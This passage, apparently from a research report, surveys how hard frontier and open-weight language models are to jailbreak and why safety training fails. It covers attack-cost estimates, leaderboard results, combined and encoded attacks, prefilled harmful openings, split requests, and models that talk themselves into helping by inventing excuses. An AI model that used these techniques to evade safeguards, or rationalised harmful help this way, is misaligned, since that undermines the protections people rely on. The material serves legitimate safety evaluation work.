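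For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the calculation gives an infinite cost, because no candidate worked and it divides by zero. But 1,000 failures don't prove that p, the share of all candidates that work, is zero. The chance that n independent candidates all fail is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 failures, one can be 95 percent confident that p is below 0.3 percent. If so, an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average, which would cost about $1,700 at $5 each.

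This is a lower bound on the effort an attacker needs, and it is far from proving safety. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a share just under 0.3 percent would still leave nearly 300,000 working jailbreaks. At a share of 0.3 percent, an attacker would also have a 26 percent chance of finding one within the first 100 candidates.

The bound also applies only to candidates drawn at random from this stock. When an experienced tester put together 500 combinations by hand, 77 percent were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. So p depends on the attacker's skill as well as the product.

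The appendix to FAR.AI's report replaces the simple cost calculation with a more detailed one. It starts with the price of a single query, based on the amount of text and the developer's prices. It then assumes that an attacker trying to limit spending tests each candidate jailbreak on eight harmful requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. If at least four succeed, the attacker tests the candidate on about 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes this second test. For chemical weapons requests to Grok 4.5, the estimated cost is $102, compared with $719 without the eight-request test.

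The appendix also adjusts for redundancy. If ten working jailbreaks are all variations on one trick, the product arguably has one weakness rather than ten. FAR.AI measures how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks shares and raises the estimated cost when the successful ones are near-duplicates. This adjustment is hard to justify for an attacker who picks at random, because the length of the search depends only on the share of candidates that work. It makes more sense as an allowance for repairs, since a developer who blocks the shared trick stops all ten jailbreaks.

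The appendix gives a minimum cost of $14,200 where the random search found nothing, far more than the $1,700 from the simple sum. Differences in query prices may explain part of the gap. But the minimum is the same with or without the first screen, so it apparently includes the cost of nearly the full set of confirmation tests on every candidate, and an attacker who screened first might pay much less.

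These prices exclude the attacker's time, the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and the work of replacing banned accounts. They also depend on what developers charge, so if a company doubled its prices, its product would look twice as robust. Timm and colleagues present the figures as a way to compare products, and say that an attacker without their tools would face different costs. When they varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

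### Fixed and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI wrote all of its candidate attacks before the test and did not revise them in response to the model's answers. Fixed attacks are cheap to run, and every product faces the same test. But a developer can learn to block a known set of attacks without becoming much better at stopping new ones. An adaptive attacker looks at what the defence blocked, changes the attack and tries again. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of this version because of their cost, but acknowledges that they can work especially well on the most robust products.

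*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. On one selected group of tests, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

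Several of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, rather than misuse by the user. The defences were also individual techniques, without the monitoring and account bans of a commercial product. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. Their results are therefore strong evidence against trusting fixed tests, but weaker evidence about how easily a criminal could break a complete product.

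Even an adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure. As Nasr and colleagues point out, it can only fail to break the defence. How reassuring such a failure is depends on how hard the testers tried and how much they knew about the defence.

### Tests with safeguards switched off

Testers sometimes remove safeguards. If they switch off only the classifiers, they can measure how well the trained model refuses by itself. If they use a helpful-only model, they find out what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed.

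A helpful-only model is also a useful standard for judging the quality of jailbroken answers. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers less in more capable models. Comparing a jailbroken model's answers with those of a helpful-only version would test that directly.

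For open-weight models, testing without safeguards is close to real conditions because, as Davies noted, attackers who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

### Measuring what lies behind a refusal

A model that refuses a request may have come close to answering it. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and give every possible next token a probability. A refusal is therefore only one of many responses the model could have written, and some of the others may be harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, October 2026) proposes measuring the total probability of those harmful responses.

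The whole tree is far too big to examine, so the researchers keep no more than the two most likely tokens at each step and stop after eight steps, which leaves at most 256 openings. An AI judge marks the harmful ones, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those openings. In effect, this estimates s, the chance of success per try, without asking the question hundreds of times.

Researchers tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next token, all four refused every request. But the average probability of a harmful opening ranged from 0.2 percent for a Llama model to 21 percent for a Mistral model. In a further test with known jailbreaks, the researchers sampled 100 full responses to each request. Requests with a higher probability of a harmful opening also tended to produce harmful answers more often.

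A low score on plain requests is weak evidence of robustness to attack. Two Qwen models scored 0.4 percent on such requests, nearly as low as Llama. When the researchers applied 18 known jailbreaks and took the highest probability for each request, the Qwen models' scores rose to about 91 percent, above Mistral's 78 percent, while Llama's reached only 14 percent.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside attack success rate. Their measure shares the usual problem of unreliable graders, and grading is harder here because the judge sees only the first few words of an answer. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which an outside tester may not have for a commercial product. It does not account for classifiers that would block a harmful answer before it reached the user.

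## What tests of different developers' models have found

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI had studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023, but the report does not give the number it tried to jailbreak. The report also contains evidence that safeguards are improving. In the biological misuse tests mentioned earlier, AISI's experts broke one model in about ten minutes but took more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

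For the second model, the experts had to invent a new attack, which worked about as well as the public one they had used on the first. The stronger safeguards delayed the experts by most of a working day. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

AISI names neither model and cautions that the report is not meant to compare developers, so readers can't tell whether the 40-fold gap between ten minutes and seven hours reflects one company's improvement or a difference between companies. In another AISI comparison, two recent models from different companies required very different amounts of expert time for the same kind of biological request. Some of the 40-fold gap may likewise be due to a difference between companies.

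AISI thinks the strength of a product's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer put into building and testing them. More capable models were not much harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

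### The institute's results in 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". Attackers with such a tool would need fewer of the hours of expert work that AISI had been measuring.

When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring, its experts found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 was possibly better at hacking than any model AISI had tested before, with an average success rate of 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks, so the jailbreak gave access to considerable hacking ability. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI could not verify the final version of the safeguards. The product OpenAI sold may therefore have been harder to jailbreak than the version AISI tested.

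The seven hours from 2025 were for a test concerning biology, which companies have defended most heavily, and these six hours were for a later test concerning hacking, so comparing the two figures does not show that safeguards have stopped improving.

Claude Fable 5 seems to be an exception to AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Anthropic says AISI was among the testers who found none before the model's launch in June 2026. AISI had made its statement about "every system" six months earlier. How long AISI spent testing Fable is not public, so the result could reflect stronger safeguards, a shorter test or both.

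### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI names the models it tests, which makes developers easier to compare. For its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical content that is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half made the harmful purpose obvious.

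The researchers tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and another 500 that an experienced tester had assembled by hand. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests in every domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 different requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of those 72.

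| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

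Nearly half of the expert-built jailbreaks were universal against Gemini, compared with fewer than one in 50 of the random ones. The tester had not tailored the attacks to any one model, so an attacker who focused on Gemini could probably do better.

The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. The researchers compared the two methods' success rates against Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. The ten combinations of model and domain ranked almost identically under both methods, with a correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap random test to learn where its product is weak, even though the test would badly underestimate how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

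FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstated the Grok result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested, but the full report calculates that figure for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one. The post also gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks alone. This can be lower than the overall figure because the overall calculation counts a jailbreak once even if it works in several domains.

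#### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the previous version. Experts built ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked against Grok 4.3 and none that worked against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they built at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, and random search found more against Grok 4.5 overall. xAI apparently strengthened its defenses in biology but not in the other domains, or not enough.

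Grok 4.5 probably does resist biology jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3, but the count of zero universal jailbreaks against it may be too low. FAR.AI's automated grader missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in the sample that people checked. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67 percent, below the threshold for counting as universal. The grader can't have missed that many everywhere, because it counted ten jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 as universal. Still, some attacks on Grok 4.5 may have worked well enough to be a concern without being counted.

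#### The two models that held

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and had found none two weeks earlier in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, from the same two developers. The test settings did not favour the newer pair over Grok and Gemini. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, and FAR.AI initially ran the newer pair at medium reasoning effort but Grok and Gemini at high.

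FAR.AI tested Fable in the week of July 13, after it had returned to the market with the extra classifier that Anthropic built in response to Amazon's bypass. The result therefore applies to a version that was stricter, at least about cyberattacks, than the one Anthropic launched in June. The June version might have done equally well, but FAR.AI did not test it.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but this may be weak evidence that none existed, because AISI had found one a couple of months earlier. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, or AISI's experts may have succeeded because they could adapt their attack as they went, which FAR.AI's test did not allow.

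### Models that refuse until someone attacks

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was not on the leaderboard, but FAR.AI had tested its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), the model refused every undisguised request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Each of the three attacks the researchers then tried succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every domain.

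| Attack | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model, unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A second attack, developed by the researchers | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A third attack, developed by the researchers | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI found it useful enough that Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft requests for the leaderboard.

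Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters or blocked a jailbreak that had been circulating on social media. The result is therefore a failure of the hosted product as well as an example of the problem they emphasise, which is that a developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

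A perfect refusal rate would have been less common a year earlier. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected scores from HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford University. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
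| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The averages hide most of the variation because they include tests for social bias and for wrongly refusing harmless requests, and all six models did well on both. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Grok 4's score was less than half of GPT-5's.

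By mid-2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all but one of FAR.AI's 360 plain requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of them. FAR.AI's requests differ from HarmBench's, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. But Google's and DeepSeek's models seem to have become much better at refusing people who ask openly, while remaining easy to misuse for people who don't. The ranking of developers has hardly changed. OpenAI and Anthropic led in November 2025 and again on FAR.AI's leaderboard eight months later.

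Some harmful requests got through because developers had not trained their models to refuse them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that in 2025 FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful things, such as joining an extremist cause or committing violence. Many leading models did so in their ordinary public versions, without a jailbreak. After FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' next versions (an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1) tried much less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points.

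The quick drop suggests that the developers had overlooked this kind of harm and that it was not especially hard to train against. But FAR.AI measured the drop on requests made without any attack, and DeepSeek's results are a reason not to assume that the new refusals would withstand one.

### Results for newer models

FAR.AI tested its four models in the summer, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced theirs. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes more recent figures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, and it covers 54 models. The figures for three models from November 2026 are:

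| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI still did better than Google, by a factor of about four for chemical weapons and two for biological ones, but that looks like a much smaller gap than FAR.AI found in July. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the two testers also count different things. An attack that works on 70 percent of requests would add a great deal to Gray Swan's break rate but nothing to FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, because it falls below the threshold. A modest difference in how often two products fail can therefore produce a very large difference in the number of universal jailbreaks.

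Even against GPT-6.2 Astra, about one attempt in 70 (1.4 percent) succeeded. The attempts used jailbreaks, many of which came from Gray Swan's public competitions, so they were harder to resist than plain requests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

The largest of these tests by number of attempts was a competition that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, whose names they did not know, and broke the safeguards 157,308 times. Of the 24 models that Gray Swan ranks, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent.

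All 24 models therefore failed at least occasionally. If participants had spread their messages evenly, even GPT-6.1 Terra would have failed more than 600 times. But each break in this competition is a single success, and an attacker planning something complicated would need many. Nearly three quarters of the participants never broke a model, although they had chosen to enter a jailbreaking contest, so the failures recorded for every developer depend heavily on a skilled minority.

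Other testers have reached similar conclusions with less detail. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates were as high as 88 percent. No model was fully resistant, but that could describe a model that failed once or one that failed nearly every time.

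On December 1, the research firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The index includes a test that uses common jailbreaking techniques. The firm tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without outer classifiers, because an attacker would do the same.

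The index gives refusals more weight than helpful answers and leaves out subjects where people disagree about the right response. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release models, helped write the list of risks it draws on. Their involvement is a reason to examine the choice of subjects, although the focus on harms that nearly everyone condemns gives a developer less room to skew the results.

#### Products that change after the test

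A developer can change its safeguards without releasing a new model, so a test result can go out of date while the product keeps the same name. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, now watches for such changes by regularly repeating its BioTIER benchmark, which has 542 biology prompts ranging from harmless questions to topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers tests of models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5.

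Most of the models barely changed in that month, but one of Anthropic's went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent. A measurement of its caution from October would have been wrong by the second week of November. SecureBio had earlier found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

These prompts don't use jailbreaks, so they don't show whether Anthropic's model became easier to jailbreak. A classifier that lets more harmless questions through may also let through more disguised harmful ones, unless the developer has made it better at telling the two apart.

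### Who gets to test

FAR.AI tested the four models on its leaderboard through the APIs that the developers sell to customers. It needed no special permission, and its results apply to the safeguards a paying attacker would face. But it could not switch off one layer of a product's safeguards to test the others separately.

For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI's model before release to see whether it would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The classifiers for cyberattacks were turned off because they might have stopped the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, also with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

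OpenAI's cyber safeguards were already off when AISI ran these tests, so the results are not jailbreaks and provide no evidence about how strong those safeguards are.

AISI depends on the developers' cooperation for this kind of access. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said his team at AISI had worked with "most of the Frontier Labs", and mentioned tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

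AISI's public list of posts includes no similar agreement with xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer. AISI may have tested their products without announcing it, and it can download open-weight models without asking. But a developer that sells a closed model can decline to give AISI an early version or to turn off its classifiers. If developers with weak safeguards are more likely to decline, the products that AISI studies most closely will be better defended than average.

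A US government centre for AI standards helped the company Scale AI build a test of how models handle chemistry that could be used for both research and weapons. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that government specialists advised on which questions to include. The test checks whether models notice that a question may have a harmful purpose. This helps in judging safety training, but the test does not attack a product's safeguards.

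Outside testers also have to decide how much to publish. FAR.AI removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report and gave the companies a full version beforehand. AISI withholds the names of the models in its main comparison. This secrecy keeps criminals from getting attacks that work, but it makes the tests hard for other researchers to repeat.

### Whether every major developer's safeguards can be circumvented

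For most of the leading developers, testers have obtained at least one harmful answer from a recent model. The evidence for universal jailbreaks is more uneven. People often say that every major developer's safeguards can be circumvented, which could mean either of these.

| Developer | Some safeguard broken | Universal jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, in GPT-5.5 |
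| Google | Yes, in Gemini 4 Neon | Yes, in Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | Yes, in Grok 4.5 | Yes, in Grok 4.5, but none for biology by expert-guided search |
| DeepSeek | Yes, in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes, in DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Anthropic | Yes, in Claude Fable 5 | In earlier systems, but not in Fable 5 in the tests above |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick did poorly on HarmBench | Expected for Llama 4, because its weights are public |

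The general claim is hardest to support for Anthropic. AISI said it had broken every system it tested. It did not say which models it meant, but they presumably included Anthropic's, since the two had been working together for over a year. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was narrow. FAR.AI's attacks then failed, as had those made in testing before launch. Most specialists would probably still predict that a determined team will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is reasonable given what happened to its predecessors.

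The evidence for the claim is different for Meta. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so an attacker can remove its safeguards and hardly needs a jailbreak. AISI says this removal can be done cheaply. The same reasoning does not apply to Meta's newer Muse Spark if people can use it only through Meta's own service, and FAR.AI's leaderboard did not include Muse Spark.

Several other developers have even less of a public record. The Future of Life Institute table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as not evaluated. AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026, but they measured its hacking ability without measuring how hard it was to get the model to attempt hacking.

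## Why trained refusals fail under attack

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model trained to refuse can still be made to answer, and these explanations call for different fixes. For instance, a developer can add missing training examples, but training cannot help a model tell apart two people who type the same words.

### Helping and refusing pull against each other

A commercial model has to follow instructions and also refuse some of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken*. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would disobey a harmless-looking instruction or make the text read oddly. The model's training to be helpful and fluent then works against its safety training.

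The three researchers tested the idea on the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. In one experiment, they added instructions that discouraged the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 answered a quarter of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed the instructions and left everything else alone, it answered none. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

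Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the goal that developers set in training. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT rewarded answers that people liked and penalised the model for drifting too far from the base model's way of writing. Safety was one consideration among several, so the others could outweigh it on some prompts. A larger model with the same training goal would have the same conflict. The evidence for this explanation was indirect, because the researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

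This explanation still has support in 2026. In their survey of attacks, Xu and colleagues attribute the success of manipulative prompts to a universal tendency of language models to be helpful and follow instructions. Developers have tried to resolve the conflict between helpfulness and safety by ranking instructions and by training models to give partial answers. These methods probably help, but a developer that also penalises needless refusals is still training for both aims. It can't drop either one, since a model that refused every request, for example, would be safe but useless.

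### Models understand more than safety training covers

A base model learns from an enormous range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. The model can therefore follow requests in forms that its safety training never included, and it may carry out a harmful request in one of those forms instead of refusing it. Wei and colleagues called this "mismatched generalization".

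Greater ability can make a model vulnerable to attacks that a weaker model can't understand. When requests were disguised with a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to 3 percent. GPT-4, the stronger model, could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34 percent. But scale helped against role-playing attacks, which worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

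Developers can train against any disguise they know about, but attackers can combine disguises. Against Claude v1.3, three techniques worked on 0, 16 and 38 percent of the requests when used separately, and on 66 percent when used together. The separate figures add up to only 54 percent, so the combination must have worked on some requests that none of the techniques worked on alone. Claude v1.3 had apparently had special training against harmful role-play, and it resisted every role-playing attack, but each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one of the other methods.

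*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested newer defences with combined attacks and also found support for this explanation. Combined attacks are hard to defend against because there are a huge number of possible combinations and an attacker needs only one that works.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". A weak filter can't flag a request it can't read. They also thought that scale alone would not solve the problem, which fits AISI's finding that robustness depends more on a developer's effort than on a model's ability. But FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts against reading the 2023 paper as a prediction that every model would stay easy to break.

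### Refusals often depend on the first few words

A third explanation concerns where in an answer safety training takes effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied small open-weight models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families. The Llama chat model began its answers to 96 percent of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

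The researchers took the base models, which had no safety training, and started their responses with the opening words of a refusal. The Llama base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 69 percent to as low as 2 percent, and Gemma's fell from 85 percent to 1 percent. Base models have already learned that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore produce a well-behaved model by changing little more than the first few words of its responses.

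Safety training seems to have mainly changed how the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied begin their answers. The researchers compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time, as both processed a harmful answer. The two models' predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. So if an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, the chat model behaves much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model continued harmfully 42 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57 percent of the time.

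#### Why training concentrates on the opening

Human trainers rarely write example answers that start explaining a crime and then stop and refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it scores only answers the model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

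*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training raises the score of each correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2 percent, 1 − p is 0.98. A later word may have a probability of 99 percent because it follows naturally from the words before it, and 1 − p is then only 0.01, so nearly all the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

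That calculation assumes the later words are almost certain. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50 percent. The models should therefore still have learned something from the later words, so the theory explains why training tends to concentrate on the opening, but not why it would ignore the rest completely.

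#### Training refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model by training it on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When attackers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, their success rate dropped from 42 to 3 percent, and the model lost little of its general usefulness. The repair did less against an automated search for adversarial text, which still worked on 18 percent of requests, down from 37 percent. Shallow refusals were evidently only one of the model's weaknesses.

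Making refusals longer or deeper may not be enough either. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of an answer could make the answer harmful, even after a long refusal. They argue that models need to learn to recover at any point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made progress by changing the order of the training material. Its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

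A model that has begun a harmful answer may already have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in the model's internal activity became clearer as a harmful answer got longer, though researchers could read them well only at special marker tokens they inserted. The difficulty seems to be getting the model to act on those signs.

As of October 2026, researchers still treat shallow refusal as a problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still has the model decide early, but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request, which then controls the rest of the answer. Refusals also form early in diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that refusals in these models form within the first 8 percent of the steps.

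Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against overgeneralizing from it. The findings hold for selected models and settings, and they do not show that safety training changes only a model's style. Related work reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) traces refusal to a small part of the network, or even to a single direction in its internal activity. The leading commercial models now reason at length before they answer, so the first words of the answer may no longer determine whether they refuse.

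### Harmless training can wear refusals down

Reasoning can help a model notice that a request is harmful, but it can also let the model talk itself into helping. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open-weight models that had received extra training in mathematics or programming, using material that contained nothing about crime. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 60 and 95 percent. The researchers call this an attack success rate, but they made the requests directly, without a jailbreak.

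When someone asked one of these models how to steal customers' card details from a shop, it reasoned that the person might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the request hadn't mentioned this, and then helped. Similar excuses appeared in 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they explain much, but not all, of the problem.

The models could still recognize harmful requests, correctly labeling 95 to 99 percent of the same requests as safe or unsafe. Yong and Bach also found that adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training raised one model's refusal rate above 95 percent while preserving its reasoning ability.

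Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that models can similarly recognise harm without acting on that recognition. After training on just 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests answered up to 86 percent of them. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger.

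Guo and colleagues found that training on the examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least and a random set all did similar damage. This is evidence against the popular theory that a few unusual, conflicting examples are to blame. The researchers propose instead that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the network's output. In the final layer, harmless training made refusals about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. A small later change can then disrupt refusals while leaving most knowledge intact.

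The explanation is not settled. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including that models tend to revert to what they learned from the much larger body of text they were first trained on. The size of the effect also varies a lot. When Qi and colleagues trained two models to summarise conversations, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23 percent, but Gemma's barely changed. Limiting how much the first five tokens could change kept Llama's rate at about 3 percent.

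Erosion matters most when someone other than the original developer retrains a model. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could remove much of its safety training by accident, and filtering out harmful training data would not prevent this because the documents are harmless. A developer of a commercial model can do its safety training last, or mix it in throughout, and can test the result before release. However, *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites evidence that restoring safety can reduce a model's reasoning ability, although Yong and Bach's 50 examples suggest that the loss can be small. Erosion is therefore a weak explanation for the failure of finished products such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developer presumably checked its refusals after the last round of training.

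### The wording may not reveal the harm

The problems so far are defects in training, so better training could in principle reduce them. But some requests contain no evidence of harm, like the break-in request that a security team and a thief might both type. A rule based on the text alone has to refuse both people or help both. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a verified identity or the account's history.

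A harmful project can also consist of harmless parts. Building a web page, writing a polite email about an overdue invoice and setting up a payment form are ordinary office tasks, but together they could be used to commit fraud. A model that helps with one of them has not necessarily made a mistake, because most people who ask for such help are honest.

When all the parts appear in one conversation, the model at least has a chance to put them together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests this by scattering the pieces of a harmful aim through a long text, so the model has to work out the aim before it can refuse. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model did better than the original, but neither was reliable. They also refused 41 and 36 percent of a set of harmless requests, while the original refused 1.6 percent.

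When a harmful request is split into separate questions, the defence depends on how many of them the defender can see together. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and that criminals are 1.5 times as likely as other users to ask each of 20 innocent-looking questions. One such question raises the chance that the account is criminal from 0.01 to 0.015 percent, which is too low to act on. If all 20 come from the same account, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. That brings the chance to about 25 percent, enough to justify a closer look. If a monitor can see only four of the questions, the chance is about 0.05 percent.

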